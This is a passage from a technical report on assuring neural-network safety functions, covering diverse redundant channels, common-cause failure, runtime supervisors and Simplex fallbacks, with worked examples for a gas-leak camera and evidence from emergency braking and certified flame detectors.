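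Each sensor found objects that the other missed. The camera detector alone found 16.8% of traffic cones, which are small and reflect few laser pulses, but only 2.9% of trucks. Adding the camera to the lidar cut the misses from 39.8% to 31.2%. This reduction of about a fifth is smaller than it would be if the two sensors' miss probabilities multiplied.

Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that frozen or delayed frames can corrupt the data before the system combines it, and that outside disturbances can combine with wear or a slightly shifted sensor to produce symptoms that look like ordinary clutter. Two leak cameras with different networks would both be useless if the computer feeding them kept repeating an old frame.

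### A simple channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is justified for one kind of pair. Littlewood and Rushby developed the argument for this after one of them had worked on the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

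Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. For A, the assessor estimates the usual probability of failing on a demand, p_A. For B, the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect, p_B, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would make it fail. The argument then has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would have shut the reactor down.
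2. Nobody knows how an imperfect B behaves, so assume the worst: it fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B contains a flaw is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so once p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A makes a flaw in B no more likely.

The probability of failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B. The third step doesn't hold for ordinary channels, because whether B fails on a demand depends on how hard the demand is.

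In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If A fails in testing, perhaps the developers misunderstood the hazard, in which case B may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such doubts in a term C, the probability that some common cause defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's average estimates, excluding common causes. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, so improving either channel would soon have little effect. For British nuclear systems, the recommended lower limit on any claim about common causes is 10⁻⁵.

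The formula has demanding conditions:

- Either channel must be able to reach the safe state alone, with as little shared machinery as possible.
- Perfection covers the whole design of channel B, including its sensors, and means that B never fails in the way that matters for safety. A proof that the software meets a mistaken specification isn't enough.
- If testing or analysis reveals a single fault in B during the final assessment, the claim of perfection is gone and the channel has to be replaced.
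- The figure for A needs representative tests with a reliable way of checking the answers.

P_B is the weakest part. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the condition to allow a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is extremely small but need not be zero.

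A neural network can only be channel A, because nobody can plausibly claim that it will never miss a leak. The point detector can't be channel B either, since it is known to miss 1% of leaks. A simple pressure switch is a better candidate, but only for ruptures. When a pipe ruptures, its pressure collapses, and the switch can close the valve when the pressure falls below a setpoint. For ruptures alone, the numbers above might be reasonable, with a network that misses one in 1,000 and a 1% chance that the switch has the wrong setpoint or some other design flaw. Slow seepage barely changes the pressure, so the switch doesn't help with those leaks and the formula does not apply.

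### Common causes and the shared valve

For hardware, engineers usually describe common causes with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that strike both channels together, for example because of the same corrosion, the same flooded cabinet or the same badly trained technician. For two similar channels in a 1oo2 arrangement, each with failure rate λ and tested at intervals of T:

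PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers common causes. Suppose two of the earlier shutdown valves are in series, so that closing either one stops the gas. With a yearly test and a β of 5%, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00022. Common causes therefore account for about 90% of the pair's failures, even though they account for 5% of each valve's.

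Even the first term is larger than the product of the two valves' separate PFDs, which would have a 4 in the denominator instead of a 3. Both valves are most likely to be in a failed state just before the yearly test, so the end of the year is a "hard" period for both. This is the covariance again, with time in place of the type of leak. Scheduling the two valves' yearly tests six months apart would reduce it.

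IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating β, with values between 0.5% and 10%, from factors such as physical separation, maintenance and the differences between the channels. A comparable figure for learned channels is the share of one channel's misses that the other also makes. It is 13% for the network in the gas example, 58% for the camera detector and 78% for the lidar detector in the street scenes, and between 62% and 81% for the pairs of small networks. A checklist about physical hardware can't supply these values, so developers have to measure them.

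The final element limits the benefit too. The table takes 0.001 as the PFD of the point detector's hardware.

| Part of the loop | Network, one valve | Network and point detector, one valve | Network and point detector, two valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed leaks | 0.005 | 0.00066 | 0.00066 |
| Sensor hardware | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Logic solver | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Valves | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.00024 |
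| Whole loop | 0.0100 | 0.0052 | 0.00101 |

With one valve, the second detector roughly halves the PFD and the loop stays in SIL 2. With two valves, the loop just misses SIL 3, which requires a PFD below 0.001. If the owner had multiplied the miss rates, the last column would have been 0.0004 and the loop would have appeared to meet SIL 3 comfortably.

Shared logic can also make a good second channel useless. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two of its four engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier controlled the pumps. That computer's commands were correct, but they never reached the pumps because it could no longer send data. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could have raised a warning, but the warning system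 discarded its signals unless both fuel computers had failed.

Sometimes the common cause is an assumption about the hazard. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Two detectors designed for the same underestimated leak would share that error, even if they used different technology.

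### Splitting the requirement between channels

Standards let developers divide a strict requirement between two channels. Under IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent channels with systematic capability SC 2 can together count as SC 3, but developers can claim this increase only once. ISO 26262, which grades requirements from A to D, lets carmakers split a grade D requirement into two of grade B, or into one of grade C and one of grade A. They can also assign the whole grade D requirement to one channel.

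One extra level corresponds to failing ten times less often. The figures from Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that this is about right for a typical diverse pair, or even cautious. But in the gas example, adding the point detector reduces the network's misses by a factor of only 7.6, so credit for a full extra level would be slightly too generous. It could be far too generous for two networks trained on the same recordings.

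An owner could instead split the probability. To reach a joint miss rate of 0.0001, each channel would need a rate of 0.01, which takes 299 leaks without a miss to show at 95% confidence. But if the errors have correlation ρ and both channels have the same small miss rate p, the joint rate is approximately:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the result to 0.0002, and a correlation of 0.58 raises it to 0.006, barely better than one channel alone. The owner therefore has to show that the correlation is no more than about 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues derive how much data this takes even if the true correlation is zero. For 95% confidence, it takes (1.96/0.01)², or about 38,000 leaks, which is more than the 30,000 needed to test the pair directly.

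So splitting the requirement doesn't avoid the testing problem unless the owner has some other reason to expect little overlap in the leaks the two channels miss, such as that they respond to different physical effects. Without evidence about overlap, the owner can safely claim only that the pair misses no more leaks than the better of its two channels.

### Whether the simple channel makes the network unnecessary

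If the conventional channel has to support most of the safety claim, the owner might as well install it alone. Adding the network would hardly change the claim, but it would add spurious trips, maintenance and a long argument with the assessor.

This objection is right whenever the simple channel can handle every demand within the PFD budget. The network then belongs at usage level C, as an addition for which the owner claims no risk reduction.

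A simple channel is not enough on its own when it can't respond to some of the demands. Suppose that 90% of a plant's dangerous leaks are ruptures and 10% are seepage. A pressure switch misses all the seepage, so on its own it fails on at least one demand in ten and does not reach SIL 1. Simplifying the switch or proving that it works as designed won't help, because the pressure reading contains no information about seepage. The plant needs another device to detect it, and outdoors the best one available may be a camera with a neural network.

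The switch, in turn, reduces what the owner has to prove about the network. On its own, the network must detect 598 leaks without a miss to support a limit of 0.005. With the switch in place, it could miss as many as 10% of ruptures. If there is a 1% chance that the switch is flawed, and C is 10⁻⁵, ruptures contribute 0.0009 to the miss probability. That leaves 0.0041 for seepage, and since seepage is a tenth of all leaks, the network may miss about 4% of seeping leaks. To keep the combined doubt at 5%, the owner has to demonstrate each limit at 97.5% confidence. This takes 36 ruptures and 89 seeping leaks, a total of 125 leaks instead of 598.

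The advantage shrinks if seepage is more common. If seepage makes up half of the leaks, the network is allowed to miss at most 0.9% of it, and the total rises to 445. The owner therefore has to know the operational profile reasonably well. A medium-sized hole might release a dangerous amount of gas without lowering the pressure enough to trip the switch, so testers should count such leaks as seepage.

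The network is still the only channel that detects seepage, so it has to meet its 4% limit alone, in fog and against warm walls as well as on clear days. A better pressure switch would not strengthen that part of the claim.

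## Supervisors and fallback actions

A supervisor checks a learned model while it runs, and overrides it or triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. Unlike a second detector, it doesn't look for gas. It can often share the model's camera and computer, so it may seem a cheap way to reduce how often seeping gas is missed, a case where the pressure switch can't help.

How much a supervisor helps depends on what happens when it rejects an input. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an early design of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking prototype whose supervisor is called a safety cage. In that design, the cage was meant to remedy missed pedestrians by having the car ask the driver to take over if an image looked very unlike the training data. In the version that *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* documents, a rejection stops the car from braking, so the cage caused the system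 to miss more pedestrians.

When the supervisor at the gas plant rejects the network's output, the system could close the valve or call an operator. If it does neither, the supervisor can't prevent the harm from a wrong "no gas" output.

### Checking the input

An input monitor receives the picture, sometimes with readings from other instruments, and determines whether the network should handle it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates two versions that earlier work often mixed up.

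An operating-domain monitor applies written rules to measurable conditions. For a landing aircraft, it checks whether the position and attitude are within the permitted approach. At the gas plant, it could read a visibility sensor and report fog. Engineers can verify these rules the same way they verify other software.

An unfamiliar-input monitor compares each image with the training data. Dario and colleagues calculate the image's brightness, colour saturation, edge content and entropy (how varied its pixels are), and reject it if any of these values is extreme compared with the training images. Neither monitor needs the network's output, so both can finish before the network runs.

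Input monitors can't detect that a model has missed a hazard when the image resembles those it was trained on. If a plume has the same temperature as the wall behind it, the image looks like one with no plume and passes every check. TR 5469 also warns that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs are as complex as images.

### Checking the output

An output monitor compares the network's answer with known limits, earlier answers or a second calculation. It could reject a command to open a valve to 140%, or a detected object that vanishes for one image and then returns. Comparing a number with a limit is almost instant, but a check across several images has to wait for those images to arrive.

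*MarMot* (2023) describes a more elaborate check for driving networks. It gives the network altered copies of an image, such as a mirrored or darker one, and tests whether the output changes as expected. On one small rover's circuit, when unusual images caused no failure, the mirror check raised false alarms 50% of the time and the brightness check 23%. In another test on the rover, the monitors' performance dropped significantly once the calculation allowed for a small delay.

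A plausible wrong answer passes all such limits. "No gas" is the correct output almost every second of the year, so no limit can exclude it. A network that flickers between "gas" and "no gas" might attract attention, but one that misses the leak in every image would output a steady "no gas" and go unnoticed.

### Checking the internal state

The third kind of monitor checks whether the network's internal values, or its confidence score, resemble those that accompany correct answers. It cannot do this until the network has at least partly processed the picture.

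An early monitor, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), records which of the network's units are active for known traffic signs and warns when a new pattern differs too much from those recorded. It warned on 4.58% of inputs, and the network was wrong in 54.54% of those cases. The second figure is the monitor's precision, so it doesn't measure how many errors the monitor missed. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% with about the same detection rate. Some of its other monitors had no false alarms, but they almost never warned.

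These monitors can't detect confident mistakes. TR 5469 notes that classifiers often fail silently, with outputs that are wrong but confident. If the picture contains no trace of the gas, the values the network calculates from it won't contain one either.

### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

Dario and colleagues tested their two input monitors and one internal-state monitor on a small network that locates runways during landing. They did not test an output monitor. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard that also counts a badly placed outline as an error. The shares below are calculated from their published rates.

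| Monitor | Errors it catches | Correct answers it rejects | Errors among the accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal state | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of the network's wrong and correct answers. The first two monitors did barely better. All three together rejected about 41% of the images, and the network was still wrong on nearly 18% of the rest. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use.

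The results also varied with the type of disturbance. When the team added slight noise to the images, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected 99.8% of them, which caught every error but left almost no images to guide the landing. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the same monitor caught only 16% of the errors. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the internal-state monitor caught 6% of those errors.

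Monitors built for one kind of failure do better. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when a detector has missed a person. On ordinary photographs, the detector missed 35.7% of people overall but only 15.5% in the photographs the monitor accepted, so the monitor caught at least 57% of the misses. Three methods that only look for unfamiliar patterns inside the detector left the miss rate at 34.5% or higher.

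*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports on a monitor for a neural network in a vehicle. Two other studies use simulated robots. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) predicts failed tasks with a monitor that keeps learning. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests several monitors, including a simple one that raises an alarm when the robot arm stops making progress.

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | False alarms |
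|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 2,693 ordinary photographs | At least 57% | 5% (the target) |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Photographs in bad weather | At least 16% | Same threshold |
| *Taming Silent Failures* | 31 silent failures, 100 normal scenarios | 94% | 0% |
| *Streaming Failure Forecasting* | One set of simulated robot tasks | 94% | 8% |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, progress monitor | 66 failures of a simulated arm | 88% | 7% |

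The row with the best results is based on the least data. Catching 29 of 31 failures shows only that the detection rate is at least about 81%, at 95% confidence. With no false alarms in 100 scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

There is a different reason to be cautious about the 88%. Every failed task in that study ran until a time limit, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared only the early part of each task, the progress monitor's score for telling failures from successes fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

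False-alarm rates also tend to rise outside the original test. One learned monitor in the same study had a target rate of 5% but reached 26.5% on new tasks. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the rate rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together.

### What a supervisor does to the leak budget

If the network misses a leak with probability p and the supervisor catches a share c of those misses, the probability that remains is:

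Residual miss probability = p × (1 − c)

With p at 0.005 and c at 60%, this gives 0.002. The PFD of the whole loop falls from 0.010 to 0.007, provided every rejection closes the valve.

The supervisor's 60% catch rate has to be measured on leaks the network actually missed, which are scarce. A network that misses one leak in 200 must be tested on about 12,000 leaks to produce 60 misses. If the supervisor catches 36 of them, the result supports a catch rate of only about 49% at 95% confidence, which leaves a combined miss rate of 0.0026. Testing the network and supervisor together would be simpler, because 1,497 leaks without a joint miss would directly support a combined miss rate of 0.002.

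Developers can produce misses faster by degrading the images, but these may not represent the misses that occur in operation. Suppose a team adds artificial fog to its clips, and the supervisor catches 90% of the resulting misses. In the earlier breakdown by triggering condition, fog accounted for 0.0006 of a total miss probability of 0.0042. If the supervisor catches nothing else, the total falls only to about 0.0037, a reduction of 13%.

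Results from other systems can't replace testing a monitor with the model it will supervise. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much hazard a monitor removes, how much remains and how much the monitor reduces availability. It stresses that the results apply only to the model and operating domain tested. A 57% catch rate for pedestrians that a model missed therefore can't count toward certifying a monitor for missed gas.

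False alarms are a bigger problem for a shutdown loop than for most of these systems. At one image a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 4,320 false alarms a day, and even 0.125% means 108. Requiring several rejections in a row would remove many of these, but fog or a dirty lens can cause rejections for hours.

Suppose the owner reduces this to one false alarm a year. If there is one leak every ten years, the network misses a leak about once every 2,000 years, and the supervisor catches one of those misses about every 3,300 years. The plant would then have about 3,300 false alarms for every miss caught. The owner might accept that if each alarm only sends a technician to look, but probably not if each one stops the plant.

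### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useful only if there is still time to act. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulated robot's state at regular intervals and restarted it from each point. They either let it carry on or ran a scripted recovery in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and pulled back. Only 14 of the 66 failures had any point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. With the scripted recovery as a second option, the number rose to 34.

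For those 34, the last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of 220, but the progress monitor raised its alarms at step 133 on average. On this evidence, the monitor looks much less useful than its 88% detection rate suggests. However, "recoverable" here means that the robot could still finish the task, and a robot that can no longer finish may still be able to stop safely.

A shutdown valve can close at any time, but gas keeps escaping until it does. The time allowance therefore has to cover the leak camera's supervisor, the confirmation rule and the valve. If the gas can reach a dangerous concentration in 30 seconds and the valve takes 10 seconds to close, an operator who needs two minutes to check a rejected picture will be too late.

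### Handing over to a simple controller

A supervisor is easiest to justify when the fallback is a controller that engineers can analyse fully. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller, which need not be trusted, normally runs the equipment, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted one when necessary.

The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the equipment safe after the complex controller's command is carried out. It doesn't need to assess whether the command is a good one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the equipment safe from that point on. For a rover, *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) defines a state as recoverable if the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

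Suppose a learned model controls a compressor that feeds a vessel, and the vessel is safe up to 50 bar. The pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar a second, and the shutdown valve takes ten seconds to close. The pressure could rise by 2 bar in that time, so the last recoverable pressure is 48 bar. A monitor that checks once a second has to switch at 47.8 bar, because the pressure could rise by 0.2 bar before the next check. TR 5469 has the same condition that a safe state must still be reachable when the monitor switches.

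Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. In the first, a neural network balances a pendulum upright. The monitor combines the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 at balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller can certainly recover. The simple controller takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1, so that the two don't alternate rapidly. The monitor runs every two milliseconds and checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

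Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out to save computing time. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable region is cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a certified system would need the prediction or a margin that covers one time step.

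The second system is a small rover in a corridor. Its monitor and simple controller use only laser distance measurements, checked every 100 milliseconds. As the rover nears an obstacle, they limit its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stop it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, they issued the stop command within one cycle. When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the limits slowed the rover and it finished the course without a collision.

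The simple backup controller must normally be proven safe before use. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks at run time, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, the system provably prevents collisions between F-16 aircraft, even though its neural networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The checks are possible because a computer can calculate where a command would take an aircraft.

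### Safety envelopes

An envelope continuously limits the learned controller without having to replace it. The simplest kind puts fixed limits on each command. TR 5469 points out that such limits can be so restrictive that the controller behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned controller. Fixed limits also work poorly for equipment with inertia, because a command that is harmless at 40 bar may be dangerous at 49.

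A barrier function makes the limit depend on the state. For the vessel, let h = 50 − p, where p is the pressure in bar. The vessel is safe as long as h is not negative. The envelope then allows the pressure to rise only as fast as:

dp/dt ≤ k × h

With k at 0.02 per second, the pressure may rise by 0.2 bar a second at 40 bar, by 0.02 at 49 bar, and not at all at 50. The learned controller therefore has much less freedom near the limit than far from it.

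The guarantee requires that some available command can always satisfy the inequality. Control engineers call a set of safe states control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one command keeps the equipment inside the set. If the compressor can't slow down quickly enough at 49 bar, 49 bar doesn't belong in the set and the envelope's limit has to be set at a lower pressure.

It also requires a correct pressure reading. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) address cases where a neural network produces the measurement. In simulated cruise control, they used data to learn which real situations could produce each network reading, and had the car respond to the riskiest of them. This prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 scenarios where they had previously occurred, and made journeys 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations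 to learned ranges that didn't include the real situation.

The method would not work for the leak camera. The network sometimes misses a leak, so a leak is always possible when it outputs "no gas". A system that responded to the riskiest possibility would keep the valve closed permanently.

### A bounded controller and a model that has to trip

A supervisor must do very different things for the compressor controller and the leak camera. A bad command from the controller raises the pressure, which a conventional transmitter measures independently of the network. The trip at 47.8 bar works however the network behaves, so the owner does not need to know how often the network is wrong, unless its errors make demands on the trip more frequent.

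When the leak camera misses a leak, it issues no command and no reading leaves its normal range, so a limit check has nothing to reject. To notice the leak, the supervisor would need its own measurement of the gas. That would make it a second detector, and both detectors could miss the same leak.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has worked on both kinds of system. Its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for the Japanese company Hitachi, in which the institute put what it calls an AI Safety Envelope around a learned controller. The controller had learned by trial and error to make a simulated robot arm move a workpiece while avoiding a person who entered its workspace. The team started from a list of general AI risks, identified those that affected the robot and chose a run-time measure against each. The measures protect, monitor or check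 the learned function, following the architectural advice in TR 5469.

In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and combining all the measures increased it more than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the robot would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but publishes neither the safety rate nor the success rate, so the results can't support a failure-rate claim. Even 10,000 collision-free scenarios would only show that the collision probability is below about 0.0003 per scenario, and only for people who move as the simulated ones do.

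Such an envelope also needs the person's location. In another project, Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a camera and a neural network locate the person, forming a safety layer meant to surpass light barriers. This network has the same role as the leak camera. If it misses a worker, an envelope that relies on it will let the arm move at full speed.

### Supervisors that are themselves learned

Many of the monitors with the best detection rates are neural networks. Under TR 5469, developers may use such monitors but should justify how independent the monitor is from the model it checks. A monitor trained on the same leak recordings as the model will probably have difficulty recognising the same plumes.

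Zimmermann and colleagues reduce this overlap by combining the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose image network that other researchers had trained. The monitor rejects a photograph when the two sets of values disagree. In the photographs that the combined monitor accepted, the detector missed 15.5% of people, compared with 30.9% when the monitor used DINO alone. The extra network has to run on every image, which they acknowledge adds significant delay. The combined monitor also lost most of its benefit in bad weather, when a leak camera would need it most.

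The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* needs only about two milliseconds per call, but it keeps adjusting its alarm threshold in use, and does so only after successful tasks. When it updated after every task instead, false alarms fell to 0.5%, which on its own would look like an improvement, but it flagged only 29% of the failures instead of 94%.

A gas plant couldn't apply the success-only rule reliably, because a day with a missed leak looks like a successful day in the records. TR 5469 also doesn't accept learning in operation at usage level A1, which covers a supervisor that can close the valve as well as the network. If the owner claims that the supervisor reduces misses, the supervisor has to keep a fixed threshold and pass its own test on real gas.

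## Learned protective functions in service, and what a model update does to the evidence

Learned models already command protective actions in cars, in flame and gas detectors, and around some factory machines. Most of the field data comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. Many current systems recognise the obstacle with a neural network that analyses camera images, often together with radar data.

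### How regulators approve emergency braking

In Europe and many other countries, a vehicle type must pass emergency braking tests under UN Regulation No. 152 before it goes on sale. The regulation acknowledges that no system can achieve the required performance in all conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists amendments on the number of test runs, the analysis of failures and robustness against false reactions. The tests apply to the whole car, whether it detects obstacles with a neural network or a written rule. A limited set of track runs can show that a car brakes for a standard target, but not how often it would fail on real roads. In March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN forum for vehicle regulations endorsed a new working group on emergency braking.

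American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of them afterwards. Nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) already have automatic emergency braking (AEB) under a voluntary commitment, as IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports. A federal rule from May 2024, which NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended that November, would make AEB compulsory on light vehicles and set stricter requirements. Systems would have to work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests.

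On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move carmakers' main compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking. A road safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. A court challenge to the rule was on hold in March, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

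### Half as many rear-end crashes

The best recent estimate of the benefit comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE did the analysis, combining equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 US states.

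The analysts did not know how far each car had driven or in what traffic, so they used a comparison called quasi-induced exposure. They counted crashes in which a car hit the vehicle in front, which AEB should prevent, and crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which its own AEB should not affect. If cars without AEB have 100 crashes of each kind, and cars with AEB hit the vehicle in front 50 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, the estimated reduction is 50%. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

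| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| With moderate or worse injuries | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| With serious or fatal injuries | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

In one study, pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 8.5%. The study recorded whether a car had left the factory with AEB, not whether the system was on when the car crashed. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so part of the reduction came from drivers who braked after the warning. The study also didn't separate systems that use neural networks from those that don't.

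### Why this is not a failure rate per demand

If each crash that a car would have had without AEB counts as one demand, AEB prevents 49% of those crashes and fails on the other 51%. That is a PFD of 0.51, about five times the limit for SIL 1.

The comparison makes the network look worse than it is, because 51% is not its miss rate. Some drivers had probably switched the system off, and some cars recognised the obstacle but couldn't stop in time. Analysts can't separate these causes using crash data. They also have to infer the number of demands, because an avoided crash leaves no police report.

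The narrow confidence interval means that PARTS measured the average precisely, but the interval does not limit the failure rate in any particular condition. If half of these crashes happened in the dark, a system that prevented none of the crashes in the dark and all of the others would have almost the same average.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is still very valuable because the driver remains the main protection and any prevented crash is a gain. This is close to usage level C in TR 5469, where AI adds protection that the safety claim doesn't depend on. A SIL 2 shutdown function has to stop more than 99% of the events it faces. A gas plant owner therefore can't use a study showing that AEB halves crashes on average as evidence for SIL 2, however many vehicles it covered.

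### Reports of unneeded braking

Unneeded braking is easier to notice than a failure to brake, because drivers complain about it. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected deceleration in these cars in July 2026. There were 300 reports when the investigation opened in 2022, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem, and NHTSA found little demonstrated hazard to drivers.

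The fall in complaints suggests the updates worked, though drivers may have stopped reporting. The fall doesn't show whether the updated cars miss more real obstacles, as they would if Tesla had simply raised the detection threshold.

An update can also introduce a problem. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 US cars after new software caused false collision warnings and could trigger emergency braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two chips, so even an unchanged network can behave differently after an update to the software around it.

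### Flame and gas detectors with SIL 3 certificates

Process plants have used a certified detector with a neural network since 2009. The FL4000H, from General Monitors, detects fire with several infrared sensors. A diagram in a brochure from General Monitors' parent company (MSA, 2024) shows "neural network classification" between the processed sensor signals and the outputs. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) explains that the network helps the detector ignore lightning, arc welding and reflected sunlight. If the alarm trips a shutdown without anyone's approval, the network is at usage level A1.

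FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) declares a single detector fit for low-demand functions up to SIL 3, with a PFD of 0.000024. The hardware failure rates on the certificate account for this whole figure. Hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. With a proof test every 90 days, they last 1,080 hours on average, plus four hours for repair. Failures that the diagnostics catch occur at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and also take four hours to repair:

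1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,084 + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 ≈ 0.000024

This leaves no allowance for fires that the network fails to recognise. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of missing a fire is at most 0.000024, the maker would have needed about 125,000 test fires without a miss.

The certificate also covers Part 3 of IEC 61508, so it addresses the software as well as the hardware, but it contains no miss rate for the network. According to PROCESS Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry*, the detector has a separate certificate under EN 54-10, the European standard for flame detectors. EN 54-10 includes tests with real fires, which are more relevant to misses, but a small set of standard fires can't establish a miss rate near the SIL 3 limit.

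The same manufacturer's Observer-i is even more like the leak camera in the running example. It detects the ultrasonic noise of escaping gas with a network trained on recordings of leaks and industrial background noise (General Monitors, 2024). Users can also choose a classic mode with a fixed sound threshold. MSA (2023) lists a SIL 3 certificate from FM Approvals and a detection range of 28 metres when using the network in medium to low background noise. That range helps users decide where to put the device, but it doesn't measure how likely the device is to miss a leak.

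SIL certificates normally include hardware figures. Risknowlogy's *Mütec MTP200-SIL O2 Oxygen Analysers Receive SIL 2 Certification* (2026) calls certification "a verified set of numbers" and attributes the analyser's SIL 2 to two of them, the rate of undetected dangerous failures and the share of failures that are safe or detected. These figures suit an instrument that mostly fails because something breaks, but they leave out a large part of the risk for one that has to recognise a pattern.

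### Person detection around machines and trains

Machine builders often use performance levels (PL), which run from a to e. PL c roughly corresponds to SIL 1 and PL d to SIL 2.

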